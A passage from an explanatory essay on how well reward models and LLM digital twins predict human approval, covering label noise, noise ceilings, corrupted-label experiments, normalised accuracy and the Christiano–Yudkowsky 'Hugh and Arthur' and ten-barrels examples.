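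In both exceptions there is still a fact to predict, but it isn't linked to approval, so a system can have perfect true accuracy about what people would click and learn little about what they want. To tell whether answers reflect approval, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions after some time, rewording them, reversing the order of the options, and checking whether a person's answers to related questions fit together. Someone who repeats only about half of their yes-or-no answers is doing no better than chance. Even these checks miss differences in how raters interpret a question, because two raters can each answer consistently if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

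The researchers chose PRISM and PluriHarms because both contain repeated or similar items scored by the same person, which they say more widely used datasets lack. With only one answer from each person, developers can't tell a firm opinion from a passing one or from no opinion. They could ask the person again. Christiano relied on Hugh approving of the action "consult Hugh" to prevent deep misunderstandings. Consulting Hugh works when he has a view that Arthur doesn't know, but if he has no view, he will probably answer anyway, and his answer may depend on how Arthur asks.

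## What accuracy against recorded ratings measures

Developers record people's ratings and test models against them. The resulting accuracy figure measures fit, or how closely the model's predictions match those ratings. How well fit indicates the model's accuracy about what people would judge depends on which pairs of answers the developers chose, how they combined the raters' judgements, and whether the raters' mistakes were independent.

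### From pairs of answers to a percentage

A model's held-out accuracy is the share of answer pairs kept out of training in which it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. To calculate it, developers first have to select the pairs and settle on one "correct" choice for each.

The choice of pairs can affect the result as much as the choice of model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives two scores for the same small judge, a language model that reads answers and decides which is better. It scored 76.9% on RewardBench, a common test for reward models, and 54.4% on RewardBench 2, its harder successor. The number of options in a test also matters, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four.

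Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that reducing graded rankings to "chosen" and "rejected" discards information. A slight preference then counts as much as a strong one. If raters could rate two answers as equal, developers have to drop the ties or break them. Dropping them probably makes the test easier, because ties tend to be the hardest pairs to judge.

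If several people judge each pair, a model's measured accuracy also depends on how the developers handle disagreement among them. Suppose five people judge 100 pairs. They are unanimous on 60 and split three to two on the other 40. A model agrees with the raters on 57 of the unanimous pairs and with the majority on 26 of the split ones. Its accuracy is 83% against the majority vote, 95% if the developers drop the split pairs, and 78% if they compare the model with every individual vote. The last figure is lower than the first because even a model that picks the majority's answer on a split pair disagrees with two of the five people.

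In real data, raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that raters took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compared the same answers. They disagreed much less about harmlessness, where 87.1% of the examples had fully consistent judgements.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) objects to dropping disputed items because users will still meet such cases after the system is released. It cites a study of 24,000 tweets in which the crowdsourcing platform reported 92% agreement between raters. A majority of raters labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and all of them did so for only 1.3%. The high agreement presumably came from the many tweets that hardly anyone found hateful, while raters disagreed about most of the possible hate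 speech.

Developers can also skip the pairs on which the model is least certain. Wang and colleagues' model produces a range of scores for each answer, which gives an estimate of how uncertain its choice is. When they removed the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the most uncertainty, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 80.8% to 88.1%, so the model was right on only about 64% of the pairs they removed. Skipping pairs is useful if a person can judge the uncertain cases, but an agent like Arthur, who seldom asks, has to act on them anyway.

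### What independent noise does to the score

Even a perfect predictor will disagree with some recorded ratings, because people misclick, lose concentration or waver. To see how much this lowers the score, suppose a person chooses between two options, and define the counterfactual rating as the choice they would make most often if asked repeatedly. The predictor matches that choice with probability a, and the recorded rating matches it with probability q. Suppose also that the predictor's errors are unrelated to the errors in the recorded ratings.

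The predictor agrees with the label if both match the counterfactual rating, which has probability aq. They also agree if both miss it, because with two options there is only one wrong answer. The probability of that is (1 − a)(1 − q), so:

observed agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With a = 0.9 and q = 0.75, this comes to 0.675 + 0.025, or 0.70, so a predictor that is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 70% of the time. A perfect predictor (a = 1) scores only 0.75 because the ratings are inconsistent. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

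Developers who know q can rearrange the formula to recover the true accuracy:

a = (observed agreement + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

One way to estimate q is to have two raters answer the same question independently. If each is right with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.625 when q is 0.75. A perfect predictor would agree with each rater 75% of the time. Agreement between raters is therefore not a ceiling on a model's accuracy, although researchers sometimes treat it as one.

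Estimates of q vary widely. HH-RLHF is a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally reliable and erred independently, q would be about 0.755. Wu puts the noise at 10–15%, which would put q between 0.85 and 0.90. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise at 39%, for a q of 0.61. A perfect predictor could therefore score anywhere from 61% to 90%. The low end is hard to believe, because a small model that Wu trained on the same dataset scored about 67% on held-out pairs. Either the 39% estimate counts too many labels as wrong, or the model learned to predict some of the errors, which would be impossible if they were independent.

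The formula also fails if the predictor and the raters tend to make errors on the same pairs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) distinguishes uniform noise, which affects every comparison equally, from noise that depends on the comparison. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes the second kind as typical of preference data, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests.

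Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a = 1 and q = 0.95, and half are hard, with a = 0.8 and q = 0.55. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.75, but observed agreement is 0.95 on the easy pairs and 0.53 on the hard ones, or 0.74 overall. A developer who put 0.74 and the average q into the rearranged formula would conclude that the predictor's true accuracy was 98%, when it is 90%.

Majority votes reduce independent noise. If each rater is right with probability 0.75, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. This assumes the raters share one underlying preference. If their preferences differ, the vote gives the most popular answer, which may not be that of the overseer, Hugh. To reduce the noise in Hugh's ratings, the developers would have to ask him again, ideally after he had forgotten his first answer.

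### Ceilings for average ratings

When people give scores instead of choosing between options, researchers often measure fit by correlation. This is 1 if the predictions and the ratings lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The usual noise ceiling for a correlation treats each item's average rating X as the sum of a true score T and an error E that is unrelated to T. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

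reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

A perfect predictor would output T. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance of T with X is Var(T), so their correlation is Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(X)). This simplifies to √(Var(T) / Var(X)), the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.75, a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.87 with the recorded averages.

Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability by comparing raters with one another. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, worked with 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They randomly divided the people into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the two groups' average ratings, and repeated this 20 times. An average from half the people is noisier than one from all 25, so they applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates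 the reliability of the full group from the correlation r between the halves:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.6, for example, the reliability of the full average is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. Several of the image models that Re Depaolini and Hasson tested reached about 80% of their ceiling.

Some researchers also report what a typical person would score. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked people how likely someone would be to use each of 316 physical descriptions for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. They estimated the typical rater's score by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and an ideal predictor's score by taking the square root of a reliability estimate, as above. A model can beat the typical rater without understanding the descriptions any better,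 because it only has to predict the average, while one person's ratings include that person's noise. Ratings about women were the most reliable and ratings about non-binary people the least, so a single ceiling for the whole dataset would have been too low for some ratings and too high for others.

The square-root formula works only if errors are independent across raters and unrelated to the true score T. The Spearman–Brown formula also requires that the two halves measure the same thing equally well. Even then, T is only the average rating that infinitely many similar raters would give, so it includes any mistake they all make.

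### Mistakes that raters share

A model can fit recorded ratings better than another model but predict people's considered judgement less well. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and in ten of them they prefer the longer answer because it looks thorough, although with more time they would all choose the shorter one. A model that copies this mistake scores 100% against the recorded ratings and 90% against the considered judgement, while a model free of the mistake scores 90% and 100%. A developer who chooses by accuracy on held-out ratings will pick the first model.

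A noise ceiling doesn't reveal the problem. The raters all make the same mistake, so they agree with one another perfectly and give the same answers when asked again. The estimated ceiling is therefore 100%, and the better model seems to fall ten points short of it. Adding raters of the same kind would only produce more of the same wrong answers.

If we add independent noise at q = 0.75 to the example, the copying model scores 75% and the better model scores 70%. The earlier predictor with a true accuracy of 90% also scored 70%, so a developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model or the raters are wrong about one pair in ten.

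To find shared mistakes, developers need evidence from outside the usual rating process, such as slower judgements or questions with checkable answers. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues compiled a benchmark, PPE, that includes questions with checkable answers. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The other contains answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, each labelled correct or incorrect.

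Frick and colleagues also tested a "naive verbosity" baseline, which picks the longer answer. On hard prompts, it agreed with 59.8% of the votes. The best predictor they tested, a combination of several language-model judges, agreed with 68.6%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model, agreed with 59.3%, so by this measure it was no better than the baseline. On the questions with checkable answers, though, the baseline averaged 46% and the reward model 61%.

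These figures show that two predictors with almost the same fit to votes can be 15 points apart on correctness. They don't prove that the voters were wrong to prefer longer answers, because the two parts of the benchmark use different questions, and a longer answer may be better when someone wants advice or an explanation.

Re Depaolini and Hasson found a similar problem in their VGG models, which belong to an older family of image-recognition networks. These models predicted authenticity ratings mainly by tracking image quality. People's ratings of quality and authenticity are often correlated, so a model that mainly tracks quality can still correlate highly with authenticity ratings.

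Software can also cause a shared error. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. The corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of the examples. A test set held back from the faulty data would have contained the same errors, so a model could have scored well by reproducing them.

### Wu's experiment with corrupted labels

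Wu also measured how much corrupting the training labels changes a reward model's measured accuracy. He swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. He then trained reward models on each version and tested them on 8,552 held-out pairs with unchanged labels. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. He repeated the training five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma-2-2B.

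Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. Reversing 50%, which leaves no information in the labels, lowered it by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

The small drops are partly good news, because a model with plenty of examples can learn nearly the same preferences when 10% of the labels are randomly wrong and the other 90% still match the original choices. Accuracy on Wu's clean test set correctly reflects this. In practice, a careless rating process would affect the test labels too. If Wu had also reversed 10% of those, the formula for independent noise implies that measured accuracy would have dropped by about three more points. Random errors in the test labels therefore lower measured accuracy, but a developer with only one noisy dataset has no figure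 from clean labels to compare it with.

Other measures changed more than accuracy did. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at about 16% corruption for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Small models trained with 10% of the labels reversed had almost the same accuracy as those trained on uncorrupted labels, but preferred a different answer in about 11% of test pairs. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

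The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version 40% of the time, almost as often as when half of all labels were reversed at random. When he reversed the 30% with the largest gaps, it disagreed 23% of the time. People are presumably more likely to make mistakes about close calls, so reversing labels at random probably underestimates the damage from the same number of human errors.

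Wu then used the reward models to choose answers, a procedure called best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest from samples of increasing size. Wu scored the picks with the uncorrupted reward model. By that measure, selection with clean labels improved the answers by 0.335 points. The improvement shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% the picks were effectively no better than random ones. However, the model trained at 50% corruption gave its own picks higher scores as the samples grew.

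Wu calls the rising scores an illusion of optimisation. They would rise for almost any scoring rule, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. The complete failure at 50% corruption is also unsurprising, and it would have shown up in the accuracy. The results for lower levels of corruption are more informative, although they measure how far the picks moved from the uncorrupted model's preferences, not whether people would have liked them less. Training a system on the scores might also have different effects from using them to pick among finished answers.

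### Correcting scores for disagreement

Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers compare a prediction with each person's stable opinion instead of the majority vote. They defined a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly and attentively, without remembering earlier answers. To estimate how often a recorded label differs from it, they used items that the same person had labelled twice. If r is the proportion of repeats on which people contradict themselves, the chance p that any one label differs from the primary label is:

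p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

This is the earlier formula for asking twice, solved for the error rate p, where p = 1 − q. The researchers calculated p separately for items with different levels of disagreement. In a large dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on one of the most divided groups of comments, which gives p = 0.176. The researchers used these estimates to remove some minority labels as probable slips, and treated the remaining disagreement as real differences of opinion.

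The correction greatly lowered the toxicity scores. The best published model had a ROC AUC of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the time it would rank a random comment the majority considered toxic above a random one they considered harmless. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even an oracle that always knew the majority's view would score only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels. A model they trained fell from 0.973 to 0.726, close to that limit. The corresponding accuracy limit was 62.6% for judging whether articles were credible, but 99.7% for deciding which meaning of a word a sentence used.

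To check their method, they used 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times. The correction moved measured accuracy 27% of the way to the figure based on those people's most frequent answers. A second method, which estimated p from patterns across raters instead of repeated questions, gave the oracle a ROC AUC of 0.81 on the toxicity data instead of 0.73.

The oracle's limit applies to a system that has to make one decision for everybody, such as whether to remove a comment. A model that predicts the approval of one overseer, Hugh, can do better because it can learn that he disagrees with the majority.

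Later work has made researchers more cautious about calculating a ceiling. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, distinguishes three tests that people often confuse: matching one randomly chosen rater, matching the majority vote, and matching the whole distribution of answers. Each has its own ceiling. In the first test, if an item's most popular label has probability p_max, even the best prediction is wrong with probability 1 − p_max.

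Developers have to estimate p_max from a handful of raters, which makes the estimate unreliable. If 60% of people would choose one answer and 40% the other, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the item will then look undisputed. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 raters each. With the labels grouped into seven classes, his estimates of the unavoidable error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method.

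He also estimated what share of one classifier's errors was unavoidable. The estimates ranged from 38%, which would mean that most of the errors could be avoided, to 103%, which is impossible because the classifier would have to be better than the best possible one. After correcting for noise in the labels and keeping only the conclusions that every method supported, he claimed only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

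### Current scores and what their labels are

Wang and colleagues compared more than a dozen reward models and language-model judges in September 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average score. The comparison doesn't include the newest commercial models, so current systems may score higher. The table compares Skywork's results with those of GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

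| Benchmark | What the test measures | Skywork-Reward-V2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | Agreement with Chatbot Arena users' votes | 70.6 | 67.7 |
| PPE, correctness | Preference for answers that pass an objective check | 75.1 | 67.1 |
| JudgeBench | Preference for objectively correct answers | 73.4 | 59.8 |
| RM-Bench | Sensitivity to small differences in content, despite distracting style | 82.6 | 73.1 |
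| RMB, pairs | Preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday scenarios | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | Choice of the better answer to new, difficult requests | 78.2 | 64.9 |

Only the first row directly measures agreement with ordinary users' votes. *UXBench Pro* (2026) similarly criticizes RMB and RewardBench 2 as curated datasets that mainly test correctness or usefulness for training, not the preferences of different users. A model can therefore improve on several of these benchmarks without getting better at predicting approval.

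Newer benchmarks cover narrower areas. On *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences between legal answers, Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly 87, and general-purpose models did better than most models trained specifically to give rewards. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the better answer depends on the individual user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area.

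Skywork may predict voters' usual preferences almost perfectly, even though its 70.6% on the Chatbot Arena votes looks like the weakest result in its column. Frick and colleagues say they used so many votes to reduce the effect of individual noise. A large sample makes the percentage more precise, but it doesn't raise the ceiling on the score if each pair has only one vote. If the errors are independent and the votes match the voters' usual preferences 71% of the time, the formula gives Skywork a true accuracy of about 99%. That falls to about 91% if the votes match 75% of the time, and to about 79% if they match 85% of the time. To find out which figure is right, someone would have to show the same voters the same answers again.

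## How well current models predict what particular people say

A reward model's accuracy usually describes how well the model matches a pool of raters, whereas Arthur has to predict one person, Hugh. The most direct tests of such predictions use digital twins, which here are language models that receive one person's interview or survey answers and then answer other questions as that person would. Researchers put the same questions to the real person and compare the two sets of answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

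### Twins built from interviews and surveys

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours. The AI asked for their life stories and views on current issues, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, and told it to imitate that person.

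The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, twice, two weeks apart. The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' first answers, while the participants' own second answers matched 81.25%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85%. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 71%.

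Some later papers, including *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), give 86% for this project. That figure is for twins that had survey answers as well as interviews, while the original 85% is for twins that had only interviews.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used surveys instead and made their data public. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions each on their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic choices, which took each person almost two and a half hours. They asked 88 of the questions twice. These came from classic experiments on biases in judgement and a survey about buying products at various prices. GPT-4.1-mini then predicted each person's first answers to the 88 questions from their answers to the other questions. The model's average accuracy was 71.72%, against 81.72% for people repeating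 their own answers. The researchers report the ratio as 87.67%.

### What normalised accuracy hides

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's self-agreement is meant to account for people's inconsistency. If someone changes a fifth of their answers within two weeks, nobody should expect a model to match all of them. But the resulting percentage is easy to misread when it is very high or very low.

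A normalised accuracy of 100% does not mean perfect prediction, because neither a person's agreement with themselves nor agreement between raters is a ceiling on accuracy. If Hugh gives his usual answer to a two-option question 75% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer has a normalised accuracy of 120% (75% divided by 62.5%, the rate at which two of his answers agree). A model with a normalised accuracy of 100% may vary its answers as much as Hugh does.

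Even a useless model scores far above zero on the accuracy measure that Toubia and colleagues use. For questions with a numerical scale, they divide the distance between the predicted and actual answers by the length of the scale and subtract the result from 1. If Hugh gives four stars on a scale from one to five and the model predicts three, the model is 75% accurate. A model that always chose the middle of the scale could never score below 50%. Random guessing scored 59.17% on the held-back questions, which is 72% of people's agreement with themselves. The twins reached 88% of that agreement, which is only about 56% of the way from random guessing to self-agreement.

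Random guessing is a weak comparison, since a language model already knows a lot about how people in general answer surveys. Park and colleagues provide a better comparison in a later revision of their paper. They reran the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, after removing 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the average accuracies.

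| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of self-agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for every participant would give a normalised accuracy of 75% without any information about the individuals. Demographic facts add about one point of raw accuracy. Interviews and surveys add much more, so the twins' predictions do reflect something about individuals, but a twin that is "92% as accurate as the person" still leaves open a third of the gap between the generic guess and the person's own consistency.

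*Population Fidelity* (2026) compares language models' predictions about groups with a baseline that ignores demographic differences and always predicts the centre of the survey's answers. The models beat this baseline on only 157 of 4,440 subgroup scores.

Normalised accuracy also equates a model's errors with a person's inconsistency, although the model's errors may all go in the same direction. One held-back question asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to prevent a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. The refusal rate was about 45% both times people were asked, but only 4% among their twins. For at least 41% of participants, then, the twin accepted a vaccine that the person had refused. On politics, about 45% of people supported more deportations, but 74% of twins opposed them.

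### Testing twins on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a much broader test. They invited the people from the Twin-2K-500 survey to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, political donations and luxury goods. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes to compare. 1,784 people took part, many of them in several studies. Each person's digital twin, usually GPT-4.1 given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, answered the same new questions.

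The researchers also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information. They measured accuracy as Toubia and colleagues did, and calculated the correlation between predictions and answers across people.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
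| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model two and a half hours of a person's survey answers made it only 1.4 points more accurate than a model given no information about the person. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using only the demographic facts was not statistically significant.

The record helped more with the correlation, which measures how well the model predicts who will give higher answers than whom, though a correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. An example from Peng and colleagues shows how models with the same error can differ on this measure. If Hugh gives a journey two stars and his colleague gives it four, a model that predicts three stars for both is off by one star each time. A model that predicts three for Hugh and five for his colleague is also off by one star each time, but it correctly predicts that the colleague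 will give the higher rating.

Peng and colleagues then described five distortions in the twins' answers. They call the first insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people themselves. They call the second stereotyping, because the twins' answers were closer still to those of the model that had only demographic facts. Both comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a person's answer includes noise that no model can predict. Two versions of the same model will therefore tend to be closer to each other than either is to the person.

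The third distortion is that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The fourth is ideological bias. The twins' answers expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts' answers did. Finally, the twins were hyper-rational. Their answers showed more factual knowledge and more textbook-correct choices than those of the people they represented.

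Better models may fix some of this. In their revision, Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests with Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographic facts, the model matched the answers of a generic simulation 75% of the time and those of the actual person 61% of the time. Given interviews and surveys, it matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73%. The fuller record also closed about half of the gap between simulated and human answers on most of the distortions they measured, but it did not reduce hyper-rationality.

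These results are encouraging, but outsiders can't fully check them, because the researchers have not released the interviews, which contain private information. Three of the authors also co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. (They say that they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.)

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and did not get clearly better results. The difference between the two projects is probably due partly to the kinds of questions they used. The General Social Survey asks about fairly stable attitudes and circumstances, many of which come up in a two-hour interview about someone's life. Park and colleagues found that the interviews explicitly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues'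 studies more often asked people to react to something specific that they had not discussed before, such as a particular news article or job.

A comparison with a standard machine-learning method, XGBoost, also suggests that the records were not informative enough. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost separately on each outcome, using the same records together with other participants' actual answers to the new question. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. By this measure, the twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people, without having seen anyone's answer to the question. That is useful to a researcher who wants a rough idea of who will like a policy more, but much less useful to Arthur, who has to know what Hugh will say.

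### Predicting the average and predicting the person

A model can predict people's average behaviour very well and still predict almost nothing about how individuals differ. Wang and colleagues showed this by reanalysing 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, in which different people saw different versions of a question. They compared each version's average effect on people with its average effect on digital twins, which are models built to simulate those people. They then subtracted the average for each version and checked whether the twins could still predict who would answer above or below it.

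In the framing experiment, people preferred a risky option more strongly when the question described losses instead of gains. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins, so the twins reproduced it fairly well. But once the averages were subtracted, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins did not predict which people would be unusually cautious or bold. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26.

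Wang and colleagues calculated that if a study had recruited 90% of the people it needed, twins' predictions with correlations like these could not have made up for the missing 10% in any of the 12 experiments. They also tried an easier case, in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed how the other party rated them. A person's party is directly relevant to these answers, but the best average correlation, from GPT-5.4, was still only 0.22. Richer descriptions of the respondents made the predicted differences between the parties more accurate for some models and less accurate for others.

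Some of the weakness may come from the experiments, most of which asked each person just one question. A single answer may be largely noise, so a better record of the person might be more informative about their settled views than a low correlation suggests.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six other models on the Twin-2K-500 data and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. They also tested whether the twins could predict which people would give higher answers to a given question, and most of these correlations were below 0.30. Correlations were medium to large when they tested whether a twin could predict which questions a given person would give higher answers to. This second task is easier because people have a lot in common. For example, a model can guess that someone prefers a punctual train to a late one without knowing anything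 about that person.

Choosing between journeys for Hugh is closer to the easier task, because Arthur has to know whether Hugh would rate the direct train above the cheap ones. Whether Hugh rates more generously than his colleague doesn't affect the booking. General knowledge of people will often be enough to predict which journey Hugh would prefer, but it fails when his order of preference differs from most people's. A personal record ought to help in those cases.

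Zhang and Ma also checked whether twins' answers to personality questions are related to one another in the same way as people's. If two questions both measure anxiety, for example, each should be related to anxiety about as strongly in twins as in people. No model passed this test, though some grouped the questions under the right traits. Agreement on individual answers is therefore weak evidence that a twin's overall score on a trait means the same thing as the person's.

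People with unusual views are harder to predict. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with those of a model that had no posts and with a guess based on the general population's scores. Neither having the posts nor having more of them consistently helped. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, they often stayed near the middle or did well at only one extreme. These were older models, and Facebook posts may reveal less about a personality than an interview does. When the researchers gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead, GPT-4 could usually answer accordingly, so at least that model had more trouble working out the traits from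 the posts than answering in line with them.

A model can sometimes reduce its error by making cautious predictions near the middle. If its predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.2, it minimises its squared error when its predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers. A model can therefore achieve a low average error by never predicting anything unusual. Suppose most people give a journey with a short connection three stars and an expensive direct train two and a half, but Hugh hates short connections and gives them one star. If the model predicts that Hugh will give the short connection about three stars, Arthur will book the journey that Hugh likes less.

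### How far these results apply to approval

Digital-twin studies share the basic structure of Arthur's problem. A model predicts how a particular person would answer a specific question, and the researchers can find out what that person says. One of the held-back experiments even asked people to rate an action, by judging whether a physician's decision to operate on a patient was correct. Participants rated the decision better when the operation succeeded than when it failed, although the successful operation had been riskier. The twins rated the decision favourably in both cases, with no significant difference.

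The twins were wrong about the ratings people would actually give, but it is harder to say whether they were wrong about people's considered judgement. With more time, people might decide that a physician should not get credit for luck, and might also accept the vaccine that halves their risk of death. The twins' hyper-rationality would then be an advantage. The available data don't show whether people would change their minds in this way, because Toubia and colleagues gave them no more help or information when asking the same questions a second time. About as many people refused the vaccine as before.

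The twins' errors on the vaccine question are the sort that Yudkowsky was worried about in his disagreement with Christiano. It was sensible to predict that someone would take the vaccine because 5% is less than 10%, but that prediction was wrong about two people in five, on a matter of life and death. These errors don't refute Christiano's strong claim, though, since nothing in the studies suggests that a model would predict that Hugh wants to die.

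The danger in the vaccine question was imaginary, and most of the other questions also had no consequences for the people answering them. The economic games in Park and colleagues' study were an exception, because participants could win money by deciding how much to share or whether to cooperate. In the revised analysis, a model given only demographic facts had an average error of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding interviews and surveys did not improve it (0.29). Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A model that the researchers trained on participants' own answers reached 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.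 The sums were small, so the games are only weak evidence of how well a model would predict Hugh's choice if his job or health depended on it.

Familiar questions can also make twins seem more accurate than they are. Peng and colleagues tested twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option they already have. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known experiment but none in a new one. The researchers think the well-known experiment was probably in the model's training data. A model would not have this help in predicting how people would judge an agent that does things nobody has done before.

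The studies also cover short periods. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the 85% result as strong evidence about a narrow subject, since it compares recorded answers and does not test whether a twin can hold a conversation as the person or keep up with them over time. Zhang and Ma studied change over time using surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling three of the models the date or describing recent events changed their accuracy by half a percentage point or less. The models may have failed to account for changes in people's circumstances, or most of the answers may not have depended on those changes.

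Christiano imagined Hugh spending a few hours thinking about a single decision. No participant in Park and colleagues' or Toubia and colleagues' studies had that long. Half of those in Park and colleagues' study answered the hundreds of questions in the first round of surveys in 55 minutes or less. To test predictions of considered judgement, researchers would have to pay people to think about far fewer questions for far longer, and then ask them again to see whether their conclusions lasted.

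## Predicting judgements in kinds of case nobody has rated

Researchers can check a digital twin's prediction by putting the same question to the real person. Arthur, who books Hugh's journeys without asking, will also meet kinds of case unlike any that Hugh has been asked about. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty for Christiano with a row of ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the human objects that red is nothing like white.

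### The tenth barrel

Some arithmetic shows how reasonable the AI's mistake is. Assume it believes that some fixed share θ of barrels hold red balls, and that at the start it considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. For a given θ, the chance that nine barrels in a row are red is θ⁹, and the chance that ten are is θ¹⁰. Averaged over all values of θ, these come to 1/10 and 1/11, so:

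P(tenth red, given nine red) = (1/11) / (1/10) = 10/11

The AI therefore assigns red a probability of about 91%. Its reasoning contains no logical error and allows for the possibility of white, but its best single answer is still "red", which is wrong.

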